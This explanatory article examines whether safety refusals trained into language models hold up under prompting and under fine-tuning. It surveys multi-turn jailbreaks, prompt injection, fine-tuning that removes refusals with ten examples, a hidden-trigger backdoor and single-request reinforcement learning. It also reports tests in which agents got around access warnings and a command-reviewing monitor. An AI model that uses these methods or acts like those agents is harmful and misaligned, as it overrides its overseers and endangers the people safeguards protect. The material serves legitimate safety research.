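# How safety commitments trained into model weights hold up against prompting and against fine-tuning

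## Trained commitments and the two ways to change what a model does

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. What it writes depends on its weights, a list of numbers (billions of them, in most current models) that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Once a model writes fluently, the companies and institutes that build it usually train it further to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a crime, and many also train it to act on values they have written down. A disposition that training puts into the weights is a *trained commitment*. The term does not assume that the model has a mind, but a trained commitment can be compared to what philosophers of action call a resolution, an intention that a person forms to withstand later inclinations against it.

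Someone who wants an answer the model refuses to give can either find a prompt that gets the model to give it or train the model further, which changes its weights. A common reading of the research is that trained commitments hold up fairly well against prompting but poorly against fine-tuning, even a short run. Judging whether that is right requires some knowledge of how training produces those commitments.

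### How a commitment gets into the weights

Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant.

The Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the final weights, so readers can examine both phases in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a stage that extends the model to long documents. For the version with 32 billion weights, these three stages took about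 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors. Post-training took about nine days, including running each stage several times to find good settings.

Suppose someone asks for a letter to a person's employer that makes false accusations to ruin the person's reputation. A base model, which has not been post-trained, treats the request as text to continue. It might write the letter, produce another request of the same kind as if continuing a list, or write an indignant forum reply, since web text contains all of these.

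Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests with the replies it wants and trains the model to reproduce those replies. If requests like the one for the letter are paired with polite refusals, the model becomes likely to refuse them. Preference training comes next. The developer supplies two replies to the same request, and training makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more common. Safety examples are a small part of the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe up to the reinforcement learning stage, reports using 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the mix, contributes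 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the published versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model (7 billion weights) from each training stage. They put each harmful request to each version once and had another model judge the answers. On the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests, and the rate fell to 3.0% after the supervised stage. Preference training raised it again, reinforcement learning brought it partly back down, and the finished model stood at 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after the supervised stage and 9.8% for the finished model. The supervised stage therefore produced nearly all of the reduction in unsafe answers, and the later stages reversed a noticeable part of it on AILuminate.

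Base models, the "before" in such comparisons, already refuse some harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, given 200 harmful requests with no jailbreak (a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse), a Qwen base model refused 97.5%, a Llama base model 47.5% and a Ministral base model 29.5%. This is probably because developers now filter pretraining data or mix safety examples into it. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a base model deliberately pretrained for safety in this way went along with unsafe prompts 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a standard one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) already mentions removing some unwanted content before pretraining, though it attributes most of GPT-4's safety improvement before release to later training stages. Testers could get an early version to produce hate speech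 and material useful for planning attacks, and the released version was much safer.

Developers also train models to do things other than refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two OpenAI models: o3, which was trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained to give the most helpful answer that stays safe. Character training is broader and aims to instill the values and traits described in a written document, often called a constitution or a model specification. All of these behaviors are stored in the same place, the model's weights.

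### Changing the input and changing the weights

A model with weights θ that receives text x assigns each possible reply y a probability, p(y | x; θ). It then samples a reply according to these probabilities. Changing either x or θ can therefore change what the model does.

Prompting replaces x with other text x′ and leaves θ unchanged, including whatever safety training put there. An attacker therefore has to find an input for which the existing weights already give the unwanted answer, and the effect ends with the conversation. Behaviour can still vary while the weights stay fixed. When Latif and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning in a small Qwen3 model, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%.

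Fine-tuning leaves x to the eventual user and changes θ. It needs a set of example inputs xᵢ with desired replies aᵢ, and a loss L that measures how far the model is from giving them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, use the standard one:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

If the model gives a desired reply a probability of 0.01, that example adds about 4.6 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. The gradient ∇L records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. Training takes a small step the other way,

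θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ),

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this with fresh batches of examples. (Reinforcement learning replaces the example replies with a reward, but it too ends in steps of this kind.) The new weights then apply to every input anyone sends, including inputs that look nothing like the examples.

The developer's own supervised stage is this same operation, with refusals among the replies aᵢ. Anyone else who can run it can choose different replies. Harmful fine-tuning uses data or rewards that favour answering harmful requests. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content, usually to improve a skill. The formula does not distinguish the weights that the commitments depend on from the rest, so experiments are needed to determine whether benign fine-tuning leaves the commitments intact.

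Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing each large weight matrix W and training only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) cut the number of trained values for GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of about three. The AI company Thinking Machines found in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on the small and medium datasets typical of post-training.

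A person with the weights can also edit them directly, without training, or alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from input x to output y. *Tampering* covers every such change to weights or activations.

### Who can do what

Most people use a model through a hosted service, where they can change only the input x. The company can see what they send and can add provider-side safeguards, meaning filters, monitoring and access rules outside the weights. When a hosted model refuses a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether the refusal came from the weights or from a filter.

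A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service also has limited control over θ. In the OpenAI service that Qi and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the customer controlled only a file of example conversations and the number of times training passed through it. OpenAI ran the training on its own machines and gave the customer access to the altered model, but not to its weights. The company can also inspect such a file and reject it. Qi and colleagues still removed most of the model's refusals with this limited access.

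Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and alter them. The holder can run any training, as often as they like, with nobody watching, and provider-side safeguards apply only if the holder chooses to install them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that methods that control the fine-tuning process, or repair a model afterwards, presuppose a company in charge of that process, so only protection already in the model at release can help for open weights. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model would be in the same position.

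The developer has the weights, the original data and the means to train at full scale. Developers seldom want to remove their own safeguards, but they keep training their models, and a later stage can weaken safeguards that an earlier one put in, as the preference stage of Olmo 3 did.

### Measuring harm and usefulness

The usual measure of success is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. Deciding what counts as an answer is difficult. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight jailbreak methods on three open-weight models and scored the replies in several ways. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language scored 96.0% when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a judge model assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing.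 The researchers read the 50 selected replies from one of the models and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

The stricter procedure follows the StrongREJECT score, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed to measure how much a reply would actually help the person asking. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1,

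score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Higher is worse. Suppose a model gets ten harmful requests and responds like this:

| Replies | Specific (1–5) | Convincing (1–5) | Score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 refusals | – | – | 0 |
| 2 empty replies with no refusal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 partial answer | 3 | 4 | 0.625 |
| 1 full answer | 5 | 5 | 1 |

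The attack success rate is 40% if every reply that is not a refusal counts as a success, and 20% if only replies scoring above 0.5 count. The average StrongREJECT score is 0.16. Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies on the same scale and found that the scores were off by 0.08 on average, while a simple search for refusal phrases was off by 0.58.

More attempts also make a success more likely. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests in plain form to Llama 2, and no reply passed the stricter judge. When they sent each request 100 times, unchanged and at ordinary settings, half of the requests produced at least one reply that passed, though the outputs included incoherent and irrelevant ones. When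 a model shows its reasoning, the reasoning can contain harmful detail even if the final answer is a refusal, so Latif and colleagues judge the two separately.

A high harm score can be misleading if the attack has damaged the model. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for the highest StrongREJECT score they could reach, with no other constraint, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged will attempt nearly any request but give little useful help. They therefore restrict their main results to attacks that lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value. Prompting attacks need the same check, because Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks also tend to make a model's answers less capable.

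### Durability and the claimed asymmetry

Calling a trained commitment durable means little without specifying who is attacking it, by what means and with what resources. One way to make this exact is to fix a party's access to the model and its limits on money, data, time and attempts. Durability against that party is then measured by the highest harm score among all the prompts and altered models it could reach within those limits, excluding any that reduce the model's original capability by more than a tenth. A lower score means a more durable commitment. *Tamper resistance* is durability against tampering specifically. Researchers can only search for the highest score, so a published figure shows that an attack can do at least that much harm, but a stronger attack may exist.

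How durable a safeguard appears depends on the attack used to test it. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster, a training method meant to make safeguards harder to remove, on Qwen3-8B. Against a short fine-tuning attack with few harmful examples, Booster lowered the post-attack StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with or without tuning the defence.

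The claim to test is that, for the same model and the same harmful requests, getting equally useful harmful output requires far more resources by prompting than by fine-tuning. Part of this is true by definition, since an attacker who has the weights can also write prompts and so is never worse off for having them. The size of the gap needs evidence, and the two routes require different kinds of resources. A jailbreak takes skill and repeated attempts, and may need reworking for the next request or the next model. Fine-tuning takes examples and computing time, but mostly only once, because the attacker can use the altered model for every later request.

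The claim would be doubtful if prompts that took little effort got full and competent answers as reliably as fine-tuning does, or if some commitments survived any fine-tuning that used much less compute than training a new model. It could also partly reflect differences in which models are tested. Many prompting results come from large hosted models with filters, and many fine-tuning results come from small open-weight models without them, so anyone who simply compares published numbers may mistake the filters' effect for resistance in the weights.

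## Experiments that test trained refusals by prompting

Most of the recent figures on how models respond to harmful requests come from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. Developers have reasons to prefer good results for their own products, and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. But a developer can switch off the filters and monitoring and test the model alone, which an outsider attacking a public chatbot can't do. OpenAI ran the refusal and jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) this way. They compare Astra, the most capable model OpenAI has broadly released, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also left production filters and monitoring out of most of its tests of its small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

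How well a refusal holds depends on how hard someone tries to get around it. A user may simply ask for something harmful, or may keep talking after a refusal and approach the subject gradually. A skilled attacker may search for wording that works. Recent models refuse almost all plain harmful requests in chat, but far fewer when the user has them work with tools. In long conversations, the results vary by topic. Against deliberate attacks, the results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets.

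### Plain harmful requests

Anthropic sends its models requests that clearly break its usage policy and reports the share that get a harmless response. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives the rates for two models from 2025, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the card for their successor, gives that model's rate and calls the test saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to 100% to distinguish good models from each other. Help Net Security gives the figures for Haiku 5.5.

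| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Failures per 10,000 | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | 273 | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 124 | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 22 | 0.23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99.71% | 29 | 0.82% |

The last column shows refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score in the first column. These refusals rose across the Opus line but stayed far below 1%. Haiku 5.5 refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, which refused 3.05%.

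Small differences between the rows mean little, since developers revise their test sets from one card to the next. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 with a near-final version of its app's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Those instructions, rather than the weights, may account for some of the 99.71%.

Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. OpenAI's models scored so close to the maximum on its standard tests that it built a harder set from real conversations, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly. Astra did at least as well as Sol on these. The harder set is useful for comparing two models, but OpenAI warns that its failure rates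 don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

Trained refusals hold up less well when the model works as an agent, writing and running code or operating a computer, and is given the harmful request as a task. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and about 82.6% in tests where it operated a computer. The coding requests included making malware and building software to monitor people without their consent. Its 15.7% failure rate on these coding requests was more than fifty times its 0.29% failure rate on plain harmful requests. Haiku 4.5 refused less often, at 66.6% in Claude Code and 58.9% when operating a computer.

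Some of this comes from where a developer sets the threshold for refusing. A program that looks for security holes is useful both to a network's owner and to someone breaking into it, so a model that helps the owner more readily will probably help the intruder more readily too. Tested without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security work at the highest rate of the models Anthropic compared, and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Claude Sonnet 5 changed in the opposite direction, according to Anthropic's card. It refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. In both cases the threshold may have moved without the model getting any better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A change in threshold can't by itself explain the results for Haiku 5.5, which refused more malicious requests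 than its predecessor while helping with more of the permitted security tasks.

### Pressure over a conversation

In the notation of the previous section, the input x includes the whole conversation so far, with the model's own replies, so every turn changes it. A request that the model would refuse as an opening message may come after a dozen innocent exchanges, as the next small step in something the model has already been helping with, and no single message has to look harmful. Microsoft described a technique of this kind, called Crescendo, in 2024. Business Standard's *Explained* cites Microsoft's finding that Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

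Developers test for this with a second model that plays the user. In Anthropic's version, the simulated user gradually steers the conversation toward a harmful outcome. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. The two did about equally well on child safety and mental health. Haiku 5.5 improved on influence operations and surveillance, but got worse on weapons when Anthropic tested it without a system prompt. These models came from one company within weeks of each other, yet they improved on different topics, so a gain on one topic is poor evidence of a gain on another. Help Net Security reports remaining weaknesses in Haiku 5.5's conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and Anthropic advises developers who build on the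 model to add their own safeguards.

OpenAI runs similar simulations for mental health, emotional reliance on the model and self-harm, with realistic but adversarial users. Astra scored higher than Sol in all of them. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, which can overstate how well a model holds up. If only the last of twenty replies violates policy, 95% of the replies comply, even though the model has failed a vulnerable user or given someone the one answer they wanted.

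Trained refusals are meant to yield in some cases. According to the commentary on Opus 4.5, the model's rate of mistaken refusals is acceptable partly because Claude has traditionally let users talk their way past them. A toxicologist who is refused an answer about a poison should be able to explain why she asked. But a poisoner can type the same explanation, and the model has only the text to go on. A refusal that no explanation could change would be harder to get around, but it would also block the toxicologist. This makes it hard to say how firm a trained refusal should be, and a higher refusal rate after many turns isn't automatically an improvement.

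#### Holding to a value when the task pulls the other way

Trained commitments also include values such as staying within limits set by a user or employer. OpenAI tests these by giving an agent a workplace task in which it runs into an obstacle. The pressure on the model comes from the unfinished task rather than from anyone arguing with it.

In one test, the agent is supposed to respect a warning it encounters, such as a message denying it access to a file. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the warning in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. In another test, a second model that reviews risky commands has just blocked the agent's command. Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. OpenAI wrote both tests after training Astra and ran them without the surrounding safeguards, so the difference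 between the models comes from their weights.

A third test comes closer to persuasion. The agent has a browsing task but no internet connection. It can reach a simulated message board, where posts urge it to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and took none of the improper actions OpenAI was looking for.

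OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. OpenAI's simulations of everyday coding work did find some overreach, such as using privileged access without clear approval. Models can also behave differently when they treat a situation as a test in their reasoning. The 19% rate of ignoring a plain warning is high, even if most of the situations were low-stakes.

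### Deliberate jailbreaks

A jailbreak test can use a fixed list of attacks or an attacker that adapts. OpenAI's fixed list covers biological, violence and cybersecurity risks. Other language models wrote the prompts, with instructions to get past GPT models' refusals. OpenAI also uses automated attackers in training. One model attacks, the target model responds, and training strengthens the responses that resist while trying to keep the model useful for legitimate work. A model trained this way might learn only the habits of one attacker. To check for this, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

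OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak requests and Sol refused 59%. The share that got through was 8.5% for Astra, about a fifth of Sol's 41%.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier models. The system card says the prompts on its fixed list were designed to jailbreak those models, so low scores for them were to be expected. If a tester tries a thousand prompts on an old model and keeps the hundred that work, the old model will score near zero on those hundred, and almost any new model will look better, including one with just as many weaknesses elsewhere. To find those weaknesses, the tester has to start again with the new model as the target. A fixed list therefore gives an upper limit on robustness, because people who want the harmful answer will also try prompts that aren't on the list.

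OpenAI's adaptive test used attackers that read the model's replies and changed course over several turns. These attackers were also not used in training and were very different from those that were. The model passes only if none of an attacker's n attempts produces harmful help. If each attempt independently had probability p of success, the model would pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Astra again did better than earlier models, which OpenAI reads as promising evidence that the model's robustness extends to unfamiliar attacks.

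Real attempts aren't independent, and figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how far they depart from independence. The security company Gray Swan ran adaptive attacks on the model in coding environments. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt. The middle column below is calculated from that rate using the formula.

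| Attempts | Expected if attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The first row alone makes the model look nearly safe, which understates the risk from a patient attacker. But the model held through a hundred attempts in more than a third of the cases, whereas the formula predicts that it would fail in almost all of them. The model probably gives way early in some cases and resists far longer than the average suggests in others. The setting also matters, since the measured attack success rate was 0% when the same model operated a computer with extended reasoning switched on.

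Gray Swan's attacks were probably prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or a file. The results don't measure refusals, but they are relevant because they test whether text can override training. Astra is much harder to mislead in this way than Sol. On 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. But that Astra version had safeguards enabled, so the difference can't all be credited to the weights. Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, another case in which a model's ranking depended on the test.

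Open-weight models appear to do much worse against this kind of persistence. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested several, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese model GLM-4.5, and found that jailbreaks spread over several turns were highly effective against every one. The testers used their own company's security product, have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and weren't told what guardrails, if any, surrounded the models. Still, one would expect this result if much of the robustness of hosted models came from the guardrails around them.

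#### What an attack costs

Success rates don't measure how much work an attack takes. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the safety research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attacks.

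This is closer to the earlier definition of durability, which measures how much harm an attacker can do with a fixed amount of resources. It also shows how much models of similar standing can differ. Nearly anyone can afford three hundred dollars, so in July 2026 the claim that safeguards withstand prompting was false for two of the four products on these subjects. For the other two, "held" means that the testers didn't find a reliable attack, and a better-funded or luckier team might.

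Successful attacks also differ in severity, but getting a model to swear and getting it to write a working cyberattack both count as one success. Business Standard reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has published a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks of a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic already uses grades of this kind. It says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards, which leaves open how many less severe ones its testers found.

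### How much of the protection is in the weights

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards in place, and the model withstood the attacks. When OpenAI tested Sol without those safeguards, the model refused 59% of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI's were probably selected for their effect on older models, so the difference between the results does not measure the effect of the safeguards. But a model that fails to refuse about 40% of the attacks on a list would be unlikely to withstand testers who could keep trying, unless other safeguards were also stopping them.

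OpenAI says it supplements the model's own refusals with classifiers, which are separate programs that judge whether an exchange is harmful. It also looks for abuse after the fact and cuts off the people responsible. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations and widened coverage of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work for many different requests. For Astra, it put more of the effort into the model itself. So if customers found GPT-5.6 harder to jailbreak, better classifiers may largely explain why, while the rise from 59% to 91.5% between Sol and Astra comes from changes to the weights, subject to the reservation about the choice of prompts.

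The Astra system card reports results that separate the effect of training from the effect of prompting, though for careful conduct rather than refusals. Agents worked in realistic office software on tasks with ambiguous instructions and opportunities for serious mistakes, such as making an unauthorized purchase or leaking private data. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a written policy on when the agent should stop and ask the user.

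| Model | Bad outcomes without the policy | Bad outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Adding a page of instructions to Sol removed more than half of its bad outcomes. Switching to Astra without instructions removed about four-fifths, leaving few for the instructions to prevent. The two models differ in general ability as well as safety training, so some of the improvement may not come from a trained commitment. Still, the comparison shows that a change in weights can prevent bad outcomes that previously required a prompt to prevent.

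Companies haven't relied on that for the most dangerous subjects. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that a classifier screens the actions of coding agents before they run. Someone who tries to jailbreak Opus 5.5 for help with hacking may therefore never reach its weights. The safeguards can also vary by user. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 refers to several access levels, and security professionals can apply to have restrictions reduced. The company can check an applicant's employer, which the model can't do because, as with the toxicologist, it has only what the user types.

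Safeguards added around the model, such as classifiers, also have drawbacks. Anthropic set the classifiers on Opus 5.5 to leave a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms, so they also block some legitimate work. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to do the same, including interrupting tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. Anyone running their own copy of the weights can leave out these safeguards, even classifiers that read the model's activations.

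The results to compare with fine-tuning are those for models tested without filters, and only some of these show refusals holding up fairly well. In 2026 a well-trained model complies with about 3 in 1,000 plain harmful requests in chat. Haiku 5.5 fails to refuse about one in six malicious requests when it works as an agent. The best published failure rate for jailbreaks written in advance is about one in twelve, on cybersecurity, and the previous model from the same company failed on two in five. An attacker who can adapt and try again will succeed more often than either of these jailbreak rates, by a margin that depends on the model, the subject and the number of attempts.

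## Experiments that fine-tune safety-trained models

Researchers usually test fine-tuning by training a released model further, sending it harmful requests of the kind it used to refuse, and counting how many it now answers. These are plain requests without jailbreaks, so the comparable prompting results are the low failure rates on plain requests rather than the much higher ones under deliberate attack.

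These experiments fine-tune models on data ranging from openly harmful examples to ordinary, helpful replies. A surprisingly small amount of harmful data has been enough to remove most refusals in many models. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes models noticeably less safe and sometimes has hardly any effect on safety, and researchers have only recently begun to explain why the results differ.

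### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies rated 5, so a reply that only partly helps doesn't count.

In the first experiment, they trained both models on openly harmful examples, each pairing a request that the models would normally refuse with a harmful answer. None of these requests appeared in the test.

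| Harmful examples used in training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training on ten examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20, and for Llama 2 the ten-example run took just five weight updates. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train a model to refuse. Ten examples can't have taught GPT-3.5 the content of about 290 harmful answers on 11 subjects. The model must already have been able to produce most of that content, and the training changed whether it did so.

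OpenAI screened customers' training data at the time, but the screening stopped none of these runs. Qi and colleagues ran the 100 harmful requests through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17 of them. Their GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the highest harm score, so a stricter filter could have caught this dataset.

The second experiment used training data designed to get past even a stricter filter. The researchers wrote ten conversations in which the model takes on a persona devoted to obedience and carries out harmless tasks. Neither the moderation tools they tried nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. After training, the harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 and from 0% to 72.1% for Llama 2. These are the highest rates from several lengths of training. A shorter run on the same conversations raised GPT-3.5's rate to only 7.3%.

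The researchers included the persona's instructions in the test prompts both before and after training, so the experiment also offers a small comparison of prompting with fine-tuning. The instructions alone drew no fully harmful answers from either original model, but they worked on most requests after fine-tuning on ten examples. The 87.3% figure therefore reflects the combined effect of the altered weights and the persona text. A user who sent plain requests without that text might have seen fewer harmful answers.

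In the third experiment, Qi and colleagues trained models on data that an honest customer might use. They used Alpaca and Dolly, which are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful replies, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. Training consisted of one pass through each collection.

| Harmless dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
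|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The damage was unintended and smaller than the damage from harmful data. In both models, refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than others. Training that changed the weights more abruptly generally did more damage, but extra passes through the data did not reliably add to it. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier training as they learn something new. The other is a tension between being helpful and being harmless, since a dataset made up entirely of helpful replies trains the model only to be helpful.

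In the same study, mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data lowered the rate of harmful responses but never restored it to its level before fine-tuning. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5's rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding ten to the persona data reduced it from 87.3% to 13.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, 250 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better. Only a company that runs the fine-tuning itself could require such a mixture.

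Safety tests run after fine-tuning can miss harmful behavior that is triggered by a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to keep refusing ordinary harmful requests but to answer those containing such a phrase. The model's harmfulness rate on the standard test was 4.2%, close to the original model's, but it was 63.3% when the phrase was added.

Other groups got similar results at about the same time. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang et al., 2023) used 100 harmful examples, which *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) cites as enough to corrupt a model's safety training. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan et al., 2023) used 340 examples to fine-tune GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

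### Training on a single request

All of these experiments gave the model sample replies to imitate, but reinforcement learning needs only requests and a grader. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used it to train each of 15 open-weight models on the same single request. The models had 7 to 20 billion weights and came from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The request was a fairly mild one about misinformation that mentioned no violence or explicit content.

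The training technique, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that developers commonly use to improve their models. A second model scores several replies to the same request, and training makes replies like those that scored above the group's average more likely. Developers usually set the scoring to favor replies they would want from an assistant, but the Microsoft team set it to favor harmful, detailed replies that did what the request asked.

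The averages below are calculated from the team's results for the 15 models. The first two rows measure harm, and the last two measure ability.

| Test | Before | After training on one request |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 43% | 92% |
| StrongREJECT score | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 66.0% | 67.9% |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 62.5% | 54.2% |

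The SORRY-Bench average before training is high because six of the models already answered more than half of the requests, which left few refusals for training to remove. The change was much larger in models that initially refused most requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from answering 13.2% of requests to 93.0%, and it ended at 60% or more in each of the benchmark's 44 categories, though the training request belonged to only one of them. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, went from 11.4% to 83.9%.

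The altered models kept their general knowledge, but not all of their other abilities. Eight of the 15 lost more than a tenth of their original IFEval score, and the worst affected, a DeepSeek model based on Llama, fell from 58.6% to 25.0%. One Qwen model dropped from 92.1% to 70.6% on school mathematics. The definition of durability given earlier excludes altered models that have lost more than a tenth of their capability, so whether some of these results count would depend on the capability test used. Llama 3.1 would count on either MMLU or IFEval, because its StrongREJECT score rose from 0.02 to 0.72 while its MMLU score stayed the same and its IFEval score fell by about one point.

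Describing this as training on one example understates how much information was involved. The model wrote many replies to the request, and the scoring model judged each for relevance, harm and detail. If every reply in a group had been the same refusal, none would have scored above the average, and the model would have learned nothing from that round. The method therefore probably depends on the model's replies varying a little, and Nguyen and colleagues found such variation when they repeated unaltered requests 100 times. Still, whoever runs the training has to write only one request and no answers.

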